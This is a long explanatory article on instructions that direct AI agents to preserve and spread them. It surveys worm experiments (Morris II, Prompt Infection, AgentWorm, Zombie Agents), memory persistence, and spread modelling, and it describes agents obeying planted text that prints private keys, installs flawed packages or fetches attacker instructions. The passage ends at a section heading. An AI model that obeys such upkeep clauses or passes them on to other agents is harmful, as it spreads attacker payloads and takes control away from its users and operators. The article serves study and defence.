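# Self-perpetuating instructions: texts that direct AI readers to preserve and spread them

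## What is a self-perpetuating instruction?

A self-perpetuating instruction is a text that asks its reader to keep, copy or defend it. Chain letters are an older example, written for people. Newer ones are written for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models now work on long jobs and leave notes for whichever run of the model takes over. For example, a model that stops partway through converting five files to a new format might leave a note that three are done. The note becomes self-perpetuating if the model adds an instruction to keep the note, copy it into every new workspace and protect it from deletion.

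"Three out of five" describes the state of a task, and any successor can check whether it is true by opening the folder. The short note doesn't include an instruction to continue the task, such as "convert the other two", though most readers would infer it. The addition in the longer note is about the note itself, not the files or the conversion.

Once all five files are in the new format, the short note is out of date and a tidy successor will throw it away. But the request in the longer note still applies, so a successor who follows it will copy the note into the next workspace, even if the work there has nothing to do with file formats.

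An instruction to preserve and spread a text is not sinister in itself. The MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software, requires anyone who copies the software to include the licence notice in the copy, and programmers have complied for decades. The definition does not depend on whether a text that gets itself copied has a goal in any useful sense.

### How a text reaches a model that remembers nothing

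A language model does not retain its earlier conversations. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and ordinary use does not change them. Each run of the model, called an instance, starts with the same weights and whatever text the surrounding software supplies, such as the developer's background instructions and the user's request. That text and whatever the instance then reads and writes make up its context, which disappears when the run ends. The next instance will have a record of the three finished files only if something puts the note into its context. Chatbots with a "memory" feature mostly work the same way, with software that saves some text and inserts it later.

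An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold, opens the file, adds its contents to the context and runs the model again. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the scaffolds of 13 open-source coding agents by reading their source code. Every agent that let the model act on its own gave it ways to read, search, edit and execute code. The agents differed much more in how they shorten a context that has grown too long. Rombaut counted seven strategies, some of which summarise the older text while others cut it off. So a text can disappear from an agent's context, or be reworded, even if no instance of the model rejected it.

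Between runs, the text has to be stored in a carrier, which may be a file, message, database entry or web page. A startup file is the most dependable carrier because the software automatically loads it into the agent's instructions at the beginning of every session. Rombaut's example is a file named CLAUDE.md with the line "always run tests before committing". A memory file is one that the agent writes to as it works and consults later. Some personal agents also wake on a schedule, without a message from the user, to go through a list of pending tasks, so a text on that list gets a new reader each time. When several agents post in one channel, a message from any of them can enter the context of all the others.

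Systems that keep text between requests are fairly new. Earlier ones mostly answered a request and kept nothing, so a text could not remain for a later reader. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) searched the code of three open-source agent frameworks for carriers whose contents are fed to a model, and found 31. The agents could write to all of them with their normal permissions. This access is almost certainly deliberate, because an agent's memory is of no use if the agent cannot write to it.

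An instance might obey a note because a language model receives everything as one stretch of text, including any file it opens, and has learned in training to act on requests that appear there. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data, so a spreadsheet does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. Markers in a model's text show which part came from whom, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But because a model learns this ranking in training, it can get it wrong. When a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, security researchers call this prompt injection.

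Zha and Wang conclude from this that reading can corrupt an agent, because the text it reads may change what it decides to do next. This departs from the usual view in computer security, that writing to a file can corrupt a system while reading it mostly threatens secrecy. Notes from an earlier instance are harder to handle than an unfamiliar web page, because an instance has good reason to trust its own memory file and can't benefit from the file without trusting it.

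### The upkeep clause and the payload

The upkeep clause is the part of the text that asks the reader to keep, copy or defend it. The payload is anything else the text asks for, such as a belief, a task or an action. The longer of the two notes has almost no payload beyond an implied request to convert two more files. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on, and they call any further change in an agent's behaviour the virus's "content". In their experiments on spread between agents, the content ranged from a love of whales to AI dominance over people, while the drive to pass it on stayed the same.

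The text survives by going round a cycle. A carrier stores it. Software, or an agent looking through its files, brings it into an instance's context. The instance complies, and in complying it writes the text out again, into the old carrier or a new one, where a later instance will read it. Zha and Wang put the core of this into a formula:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W is the writing of outside text into a carrier f, R is a later reading that puts the contents of f in front of a model, A is an action with serious consequences, and the sign ≺ means "comes before". The danger comes from the order of these events, not merely from an agent's ability to write to or read a file. Zha and Wang count updating memory as a serious action, so A can itself be a write to a carrier, which can start the sequence again.

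Each part of the upkeep clause addresses a different way the text can be lost. Without the request to keep the text, it is vulnerable to rewriting. Agents condense their memory files, and an instance that condenses the longer note has good reason to keep "three of five done" and drop the rest. Zha and Wang list the loss of replication instructions among the ordinary effects of summarising and paraphrasing, so even a text that includes a request to keep it may lose that request. Without the request to copy, the text lasts only as long as its one file, and storage fails when the user moves to a new workspace and leaves the old one behind. Without the request to defend, storage fails once a person or a tidying instance decides to delete the note, since the instance that deletes it has no instruction to do otherwise.

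Removing the payload doesn't directly break any of the steps. A note that contains only instructions to preserve and spread it could still circulate, as one with a task attached can. Readers may be less likely to comply, though, because they have little reason to preserve a useless text, and a payload can give them a reason.

The surroundings can also stop the cycle. If the note is in an archive folder that no software loads and no instance opens, storage succeeds but the text never gets a reader. The cycle can also stop at compliance, when an instance reads the note but treats it only as information that an earlier instance wanted the text preserved, and doesn't act on it.

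An instruction that doesn't ask to be preserved can still last for years. The line about running tests stays in its startup file because the programmers like it there, and the software reloads it word for word at each session, so no instance has to rewrite it. Lasting a long time is therefore poor evidence that a text is self-perpetuating. Identifying a self-perpetuating text requires finding a request to preserve or spread it and, if possible, checking whether the text disappears sooner without that request.

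Text can also multiply among language models without their complying with it. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which a shared memory stored incoming messages verbatim, so the software copied the text and no agent had to adopt it. They mention another kind in which a string of characters forces the model to repeat it but leaves the agent unable to do any other work.

Small models sometimes answer a prompt by repeating it, even when no attacker is involved and the prompt contains no instruction to do so. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, counting an answer as an echo if it opened with at least 40% of the prompt. Even on prompts selected or generated with echoing in mind, the rate ranged from zero to about 15%, depending on the model and its settings, and full copies were rarer. In one of Google's Gemma models, disabling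 16 of the internal components that do the copying cut the rate from about 5% to zero, whereas disabling 16 random components barely changed it. Models can therefore copy text through internal mechanisms that need no instruction, whereas a self-perpetuating instruction in the strict sense is copied because the reader follows it.

### Programs that print themselves

Computer science has an older object of this kind. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. The obvious attempt at one fails: a print command followed by the program's full text would have to contain, inside the quotation marks, the print command and the full text again, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice. In the programming language Python it can look like this:

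`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, which Python writes as %r. The command after it fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one, and the output is identical to the original line. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a quine refers to itself by constructing a copy, whereas most self-reference uses a name or an index. The paper matches the parts of the program to those of the theoretical self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann described. According to Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), von Neumann's machine needs a description of itself that it uses twice, first interpreting it to build the offspring and then copying it into the offspring.

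When a note asks for a verbatim copy of itself, the instance reads it as an instruction and then reproduces it as data. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) suggested thinking of prompt writing as programming in natural language. On that view, the note is a program, the model is its interpreter, and the copy is its output.

The note differs from a quine in how it is copied. It has no template and no gap to fill. It refers to itself with words such as "this note", and the instance can copy it because the whole text is in the context. Programmers would call that cheating, since a quine may not open its own source file. The reader supplies all the skill needed to reproduce the note, but this may not disqualify the note as a replicator. Hintze argues that no replicator works alone. Self-replicating programs need an interpreter, viruses need a host cell, and even people need a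 mate and essential amino acids.

Depending on a reader makes the copying less predictable. An interpreter runs a quine the same way each time, while a language model may refuse to copy the note, shorten it or reword it. But the copy doesn't have to be perfect. A misspelt word in the longer note would probably do no harm, because the next instance would still understand what to copy. Code is less forgiving, as Hintze's experiment shows. It used a very small language model, trained to recite a program of 1,791 bytes that, when run, trains a new model to recite the same program. Hintze drew 20 recitations from the model in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact. None of the inexact ones could continue the chain. In one case, the garbled program saved the new model under the name "ox.tering.model", where the software running the experiment would never look for it.

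Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who named the quine, also wrote an early account of texts that get their readers to copy them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Defines a Meme?*, a reader named Stephen Walton sent him "viral sentences" in 1981, such as "Copy me!" and "If you copy me, I'll grant you three wishes!" Hofstadter discussed them in his January 1983 *Scientific American* column, where he distinguished the hook, which gets the text passed on, from the bait, which makes it attractive. The hook roughly corresponds to the upkeep clause and the bait to the payload, though bait exists to serve the hook, while a payload may be the only part its writer cared about. People had long been obeying cruder versions, such as a 1902 chain letter that contained the order "Make seven copies of it exactly as it is written".

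### Copying a text and copying a model

News reports about self-replicating AI are usually about the copying of a model's weights, not the spread of instructions. In *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, CBS News reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that small models may be only months from cloning themselves across internet-connected devices, and that stronger models can already carry out the whole process. Zha and Wang also write about worms, but they mean texts that pass between agents while the models stay in place.

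Copying a model takes more than copying a note. To copy itself, a model needs access to the file with its weights, room to store that file, and a second machine able to run it. The copy is exact and has all the original's abilities. Hintze adds that exact copies give evolution no variation to act on, and that current models are so large that their covert proliferation would be easy to detect. A note of a few hundred words fits anywhere an agent can write, and any model that can read it is a possible host. The note gives that model no new abilities and contains only requests to use the ones it already has.

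In *The Quine Test*, Babu and P. (2026) had models write descriptions of themselves, gave the descriptions to other models, and measured whether the readers came to share the writers' preferences. On their scale from 0 to 1, a fresh instance of the same model scores 0.979 against the original, and an unrelated model already scores about 0.89. The self-descriptions produced no detectable average gain, and the statistical bound put any gain below 0.01. When the text listed the writer's answers, the readers scored between 0.955 and 0.960. A text seems to transfer little of its author beyond what it states explicitly. That may be enough for a self-perpetuating instruction, because its upkeep clause and payload are stated explicitly.

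The request to copy also covers two different outcomes, persistence and spread. A text persists if successive instances of one agent keep finding it in the same place, and it spreads if it reaches agents that did not have it before. The longer note falls somewhere between the two because it is copied into every new workspace, but those workspaces may all belong to one user's agent.

To persist, a self-perpetuating instruction needs only one working copy available to the next instance, which a startup file nearly guarantees. To spread, the text must be sent in a message, and the agent that receives the message must read the text and save it. In the sequence that Zha and Wang describe, an agent wakes on schedule, reads the text in its task list and posts output containing it to a shared channel. Other agents in the channel read the post and save a version of the text in their own carriers.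 The posting agent doesn't have to choose a target, because the channel delivers the text to whoever is present.

Deleting one file removes a text that has only persisted, but if the text has spread, an agent whose files have just been cleaned can pick it up again from any neighbouring agent that still carries it.

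## Can an instruction keep itself alive in one agent's files?

An instruction can last a long time in one agent's files, and in one 2026 experiment it lasted partly because it included a request to be kept. More often, a text stays because no person or instance gets around to deleting it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how an agent's memory changes between sessions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the change as a formula:

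Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ)

Mⱼ is the memory at the start of session j, Cⱼ is what the agent read and wrote during that session, and F is the procedure that turns the two into the memory for the next session. A text can get into the new memory either because F carries it over from the old memory or because it comes up again during the session and F stores it from there. An upkeep clause can use both routes, by giving a model that rewrites the memory a reason to keep the text and by getting the agent to repeat the text while it works.

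What the text needs to last depends on F. With a sliding window, software adds the latest session to the memory and cuts the oldest text once the total exceeds a fixed length. No model reads the text before the cut, so a request to be kept has no effect at that point, and the text lasts only if it has appeared again recently. With summarising, a model rewrites the memory in fewer words, and the text lasts only if the model judges it worth the space. Text lasts most easily in a startup file, because F leaves the file unchanged unless a person or an agent edits it.

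A retrieval store adds entries and needn't delete any. For each request, the software fetches the entries closest to it in meaning. A note about file conversion could stay there for years, unread by any instance, if the user only asks about other things. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoryDojo* by planting a text once, in the result of a tool call, and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. In some runs the memory started empty, and in others it already held about 48 harmless conversations. The text entered the fuller memories about as often as the empty ones, but the software fetched it less often afterwards. One memory system, Letta, fetched it in 56% of later sessions when the memory had started empty and in 8% when it had not. In two others the rate fell by more than 30 percentage points, to 38% and 44%.

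### How long a text survives rewriting

Suppose, for illustration, that the note about the five files survives each rewriting of memory independently with probability p. Its chance of lasting n rewritings is then pⁿ. If p is 0.8, the chance of lasting ten is about 0.11. If a request to be kept raises p to 0.99, that chance rises to about 0.90. The note would have an even chance of disappearing within about three rewritings in the first case and about 69 in the second.

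The figure of 0.8 is realistic for some cases of compaction, which means summarising a context that has grown too long. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) listed 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An upkeep clause tells the agent how to work, so it is probably among the kinds of instruction that summaries lose most often.

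Real losses don't follow the formula exactly. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules at the start of a long programming task and counted how many were missing from each summary. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. If every rule had kept the survival rate of the first compaction, about 2.9 of the three would have been missing by the tenth. The loss was slower probably because the averages combine very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, so a rule still present after several rounds is likely to be in a summary written by a model that tends to keep rules. A lost rule stays lost, though, unless something outside the summary restores it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) makes the general point that each compaction works on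 the output of the last and can only discard more.

The nearest evidence makes it doubtful that a request to be kept could raise the rate to 0.99. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted constraints into long histories that mostly concerned other matters, then had models, most of them small, summarise the histories. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Calling a constraint important raised its survival from 24.4% to 38.3% with one summariser, the highest rate for any summariser in the comparison of wordings. Repeating the constraint or stating it late also helped, though the benefit of repetition levelled off. The summariser and the material around the constraint made a bigger difference. With the wording unchanged, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in one kind of history and 6.7% in another. The comparison of wordings tested emphasis,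 not a request for preservation, so it doesn't settle what an upkeep clause can do.

A text is more likely to survive compaction if it is stored outside the summary. Salle and colleagues found that agents recover from compaction mainly by re-reading their files, so a text in a file that the agent reopens can survive even if the summary omits it. An upkeep clause would therefore be most useful if it directed the agent to put the text in a startup file.

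### Texts that asked to stay, and texts that merely stayed

*Zombie Agents* tested a text that did contain instructions for its own retention. The agent encountered it on a web page during an ordinary task. The instructions were to write the text into memory and to revisit the page, so that the text entered the context again. The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash and averaged three runs. In the sliding-window design, the agents encountered the text in three rounds and then worked through 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The text was still in the context in every round, while ordinary prompt injections, which had no means of renewal, disappeared once the window had filled up.

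That comparison is the best evidence here that an upkeep clause can make a text last. But part of the renewal depended on a web page that also carried the text and was under the attacker's control. If someone took the page down, the agent would have nothing to revisit. The experiment doesn't show how long the text would have lasted if only the agent had copied it.

The retrieval version began with a store of 3,000 entries and exposed the agents to the text 300 times. About 240 copies ended up in the store, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The ordinary injections had no persistence mechanism, but they still accumulated because the agents kept encountering them and the software kept saving what the agents encountered. The extra copies affected retrieval, and when the software fetched 50 entries, about 23 contained the text.

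Rewriting sessions before storing them reduced how often agents carried out the payload much more than storage limits did. When the memory kept sessions verbatim, agents carried out the payload in about 77% of rounds. The rate fell to about 12% when a model first turned each session into a reflection, and to between 3% and 15% when it extracted reusable lessons. *Zombie Agents* attributes the drop to the rewriting model filtering out the text as noise. But these rates measure how often agents acted on the text, not how often it survived, so some of the drop could come from reworded versions that remained in memory but no longer led the agent to act.

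Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker kind of request in *After the Attacker Leaves*. Their texts asked the agent to store, once, an entry that contained only a payload. They ran 66 trials on each of five models, using two carriers: a memory file that the software loads into every session, and a task list that the agent reads when it wakes on schedule. After the first session, they removed the attacker and ran five more sessions, each with a fresh instance.

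Models differed most in how often they stored the entry. GPT-5.4 added it to the task list in 3% of trials and Qwen3-235B in 93%. For the memory file, rates ranged from 8% to 67%. Once stored, the entry did not steadily lose its effect. Qwen3-235B acted on the entry in the task list in 77% of all trials in each of the first four later sessions and in 70% in the fifth. GPT-5.4 acted on the entry in the memory file in 8% of all trials in each later session, which was every trial where it had stored the entry.

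The text persisted but did not perpetuate itself. Nothing in the set-up routinely rewrote the files, so the text survived at a rate close to 1 without an upkeep clause, and each new instance faced almost the same situation as the last. Xu and colleagues told three of the models that they could edit or remove suspicious entries, but none deleted anything of its own accord.

An entry can also stay in memory without affecting what the agent does. In a separate test with Qwen3-235B and GLM-5, the agents acted on 54% to 83% of the planted memory entries when the user repeated or paraphrased the original request, but on none when the user asked for something else, even in the same field.

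Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, wrote the texts directly into the agent's files instead of having the agent store them. None of the three texts included an instruction to keep it. One told the agent to write code that prints the user's private login key, one to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and one to give a particular credit card as the answer to any question about money. Each trial had three sessions. The text applied to the tasks in the first and third sessions, but not to the harmless task in the second. The models ran in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which the text was still in the files at the end.

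| Model | Print the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

An agent can refuse to follow an instruction without removing it. Opus 4.7 flagged the rule as unsafe and never wrote the code that prints the key, but it left the rule in the file in all ten trials. GPT-5.2 removed the same rule in every trial and replaced it with a rule against such code. Opus's caution has some merit, since an agent that freely deletes instructions might delete some that the user wants. But the next agent to read the file may be a weaker model that obeys the rule.

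An agent can move an instruction to a file where it is more likely to be read, even if the instruction doesn't direct it to. Gadgil and colleagues document a case in which GPT-5.2 took the package instruction for a legitimate project requirement and moved it from a reference file, which the agent opens only if it chooses to, into the startup file.

Obeying a text can also make later sessions more likely to obey it. Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-printing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten final ones. By then a project file often already contained the code, and Gadgil and colleagues think this precedent made the model less suspicious. If so, the code helped keep the instruction effective, as an upkeep clause would, though the text didn't contain one.

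*MemoryDojo* measures this side effect by separating the original memory entry from later entries that contain the same text. The software did not save retrieved memories a second time, so a new copy generally appeared only when an agent had acted on the text or mentioned it and the record of that session went into memory. Across the five memory systems, later copies turned up in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the text. The researchers then tuned the texts to make agents carry out the payload more often, without selecting for copying, and the range rose to 37–63%. A text can apparently multiply inside one agent's memory as a by-product of the agent obeying it.

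### Ordinary files that request their own upkeep

Many users want an agent to look after its own instruction files. Gadgil and colleagues built a test workspace for an invented software engineer. Before any tampering, its files already instruct the agent to save any fact that might be useful in a later session, without asking permission, and to improve the instruction files as it goes: "Every session should leave the system slightly better than it found it." Design decisions go in one file, library preferences in another, and updates on a project in that project's description. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, similarly keeps separate files for its persona, its owner's profile, its operating rules and what it has learned, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026).

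This instruction to maintain a file is also an upkeep clause, because the file contains the instruction. But the engineer wants the files to be accurate, which can mean deleting lines, including the one about upkeep if the engineer no longer wants it. The note about the five files includes an instruction to keep the note itself, whether or not it is still useful.

Who wrote the text matters more than how it reads. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient of expense payments. This would be a legitimate preference if the user had written it, but in a stranger's document, someone entitled only to supply information is trying to set a rule. In later sessions where such a rule was still in the agent's memory, agents followed it 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

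An agent can only apply this test if its memory records where each text came from, and memory systems tend to lose that information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this loss "authority collapse". When a system merges its memories, it keeps a claim but drops the limits the source placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A suggestion from a web page can then look like a standing order from the user.

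Sometimes even the user doesn't know who wrote an instruction. As Gadgil and colleagues point out, people share startup files in public repositories, and a user who pastes one in adopts every line of it, read or unread. The user has only weakly consented to such a text, but it is still fairly harmless if they can revoke it. That is easier with a plain file under version control than with a hidden memory, because the user can read the file, see which session changed it, and restore the earlier version. For the same reason, the invented engineer's instructions tell the agent to put lasting changes in visible files.

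A text's resistance to deletion is the clearest sign of trouble, and a text can resist deletion without explicitly asking to be defended. When the engineer deletes the line about upkeep, it should stay deleted. Deleting one of the 240 entries in *Zombie Agents* would achieve very little, because the other 239 would remain and the web page could supply more. The direct test is to delete every copy in the agent's files and see whether a later instance puts the text back, but *Zombie Agents* doesn't report one.

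## Have such instructions spread from agent to agent?

Self-perpetuating instructions have spread from agent to agent in several laboratory experiments since 2024. In the largest, a clean agent stored the text, carried out its payload and sent it on in 63% of trials. Whether such a text would keep spreading outside a laboratory depends heavily on how many other agents each carrier meets and how soon someone removes the text, neither of which the experiments measured.

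### Email assistants and teams of agents

A worm is usually a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one out of text to target email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Their assistant saved incoming emails in a retrieval store. When the user wanted help with an email, the software fetched related emails and gave them to the model. If one of them contained the worm, the model followed the worm's instructions and copied its text into the draft, along with private details from the other emails. The user sent the draft, and the recipient's software saved it.

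So the model copied the text, but the mail software stored, fetched and delivered it. The text did not influence who received the next email. Cohen and colleagues also tried a design in which the model's output determined what the assistant did with an incoming email, so the text could cause the assistant to forward the email as soon as it arrived, without the software having to fetch the text first.

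In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the retrieval design on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails are public. When the context held 20 emails, about one reply in five contained both the text and some private data. The main obstacle was retrieval. In a separate test, the researchers made sure that the text was in the context and passed each draft to the next of the 20 employees. Each pass from an agent that carried the text to one that did not was a hop. The copying and the leak of private data succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context.

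No user reviewed these drafts, although the text and the private data were visible. Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes this to mean only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, and notes that the software must still save the email, fetch it later and give it to a model. The experiment showed that such a worm could work, but nobody released it on a public email system.

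Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested teams of agents that worked in sequence without an email store, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read a contaminated document, and the others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the resulting output. The text included an instruction to repeat it in the output, so here too the model did the copying, and the software only passed the output to the next agent.

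Lee and Tiwari also tested a text with no request to copy it, which is the best check on whether an upkeep clause helps a text spread. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the text without the request rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying text reached agents further down the line. When the software showed every agent the full message history, the request made less difference to GPT-4o. It raised the success of scams and similar attacks by about 14%. In data theft, which required several agents to cooperate, it lowered success by about 8% in the larger teams, probably because each agent had to copy the text as well as do its part of the theft. An upkeep clause seems to help most when the software doesn't already show the text to every agent.

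The researchers then put a carrying agent into a simulated town where agents met in random pairs. On average, every agent carried the text by turn 4.7 in a town of ten and by turn 6.3 in a town of twenty. If each agent meets one partner per turn, the text spread almost as fast as the meetings allowed. The number of carrying agents can at most double each turn, so full spread takes at least four turns in the smaller town and five in the larger.

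This result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The text included a request for a high score. Without that request, GPT-4o gave the text an average score of 1.94 out of 10, and the text died out after three turns.

### AgentWorm

Researchers built the email assistant and the simulated town for their experiments. Other demonstrations used software closer to what people use every day. One of them, AgentHopper, spread between coding assistants through the repositories where programmers keep their code, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

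*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *ClawWorm*, tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. In each trial, an agent with the text already in its startup file shared a channel with a clean agent. One part of the upkeep clause had the agent act on the text at the start of every session, and the other had it pass the text on during ordinary conversation. The payload collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further instructions from an attacker's server.

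The carrying agent could spread the text by three routes: sharing the address of a web page that contained it, recommending an add-on (a "skill") from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the text itself in a message. The experiment covered five models, three routes and three payloads, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. The carrying agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial succeeded only if the text got into the new agent's startup file, the payload ran after a restart, and the new agent then included the text in its answer to a routine message in a fresh channel.

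The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 51 | 82 | 55 | 63 |

A model's resistance to one route did not reliably predict its resistance to another. For example, GLM-5 blocked most attempts made through web pages or direct messages, but complied in 90% of trials when the same request appeared in a skill's set-up instructions.

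The success rate seems to have depended on the payload, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did not. By their own figures, it was 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching instructions. With GLM-5 and a direct message, it ranged from 62% for collecting information to 16% for fetching instructions.

The text could also spread without its payload running. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the text into its startup file in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%. Some agents therefore obeyed the upkeep clause even though they had refused or failed to carry out the payload. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers", and a user who watched only for harmful actions would miss them.

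In 90 further tests, the researchers took an agent that carried the text and restarted it five times. No agent deleted the text from its startup file, and the payload ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

### Why rewriting the text made it weaker

A single successful trial shows only that one agent can pass the text to another. To test whether the text could spread further, Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 for each route. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages.

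Direct messages had done best in the single trials with Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, so they could get into a new agent. They were weak at producing the next copy, because the model has to write out the whole text at every hop. On the other two routes, an agent only has to reproduce an address or the name of a skill correctly, and the next agent downloads the same file from a server as earlier agents did.

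The text changed as the models rewrote it. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for editing the startup file grew vaguer. Later agents therefore had less reason to comply and less information about how to do so. The carrying agent asked each new agent to paste back its copy, compared it word by word with its own, and sent corrections. These checks may have slowed the changes but did not prevent them.

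Exact copying depends on a single source, though. Every agent on the web route gets the text from one page, and every agent on the skill route gets it from one package in the marketplace. If someone removed the page or the package, agents that already had the text would keep it, but they would be recommending something that no longer existed. A text that spreads through messages doesn't depend on a single source, since any agent that has it can supply the next copy.

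### From one kind of agent to another

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, which a different organisation developed. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands before installing them, and loads a skill's full instructions only when the agent needs them. The original text didn't work on Hermes, so the researchers adapted it. The new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. No text passed from an OpenClaw agent to a Hermes agent.

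Zha and Wang got a text to cross from one framework to another through a shared messaging channel, without having to adapt it to the second framework. Ordinary worms, by contrast, usually need a flaw in particular software.

Zha and Wang report three-hop chains within each of three frameworks and another across frameworks. No person took part after the initial message. In one test, an agent that could only handle files and send messages passed the text to an agent that could also run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions. An attacker can therefore use the spread of a text to reach agents with abilities that the first agent lacked.

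This evidence is weaker than AgentWorm's. Zha and Wang withheld the names of the frameworks and the wording of the texts while the developers worked on fixes. They report 100% compliance from both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. The experiment shows that a text can cross between frameworks, but gives little idea of how often it would.

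In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of worm. It carries an attacking program instead of a fixed text, and the program works out a new way into each computer.

### Would the text keep spreading?

The reproduction number is the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces. If it is above 1, each generation of carriers is larger than the last, and if it is below 1, the text dies out. AgentWorm uses one startup file per agent, so counting carriers is the same as counting the agents that have the text. In the simplest case:

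R = c × s

Here c is the number of clean agents that a carrier contacts, and s is the share of those contacts in which the text takes hold. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts in each cycle of interaction. That gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new carriers per carrier for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. At those rates, one carrier would lead to about 74 new carriers in the third generation with Minimax-M2.5 and 8 with Kimi-K2.5.

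They project from these numbers how the text would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if people removed it from 5% of the carrying agents in each cycle. If all the agents used Minimax-M2.5, the text would reach nearly its maximum spread in seven or eight cycles. In the long run, 95% to 97% of agents would carry it, depending on the model. Even if people removed it from half of the carrying agents in each cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would still carry it.

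The success rates in this projection come from experiments, but the five contacts are an assumption. An agent that talks only to its owner has no contact with other agents, and one in a busy group channel may have dozens of contacts. If people removed the text from each agent after one cycle, an agent running Minimax-M2.5 would need about 1.2 contacts to pass it to one other agent on average, and one running Kimi-K2.5 would need about 2.5. In Zhang and colleagues' own model, the text dies out when agents have one contact per cycle and people remove the text from half of the agents carrying it each cycle.

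An operator who monitors only the channels that agents are supposed to use may also miss some contacts. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, checked whether agents working on separate tests could reach each other. With the default settings of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, information could pass between two workspaces that had no intended connection. The default settings of another system, Harbor, blocked the same transfer.

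A "contact" in AgentWorm was also unusually thorough, since the carrying agent could try three times. The first attempt alone succeeded 62% of the time with Minimax-M2.5 and 22% with Kimi-K2.5, which would lower their reproduction numbers to 3.1 and 1.1. At 1.1, a small further drop in contacts or success would end the spread. Such a drop is quite likely outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to attend to and people may notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect slower spread and lower success there.

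The 40% figure for Kimi-K2.5 also introduces an error in the other direction, because it counts only trials in which the payload ran, and the text can spread without its payload running. The agent passed the text on in 55% of trials, which gives a reproduction number of 2.75.

### Who meets whom, and for how long

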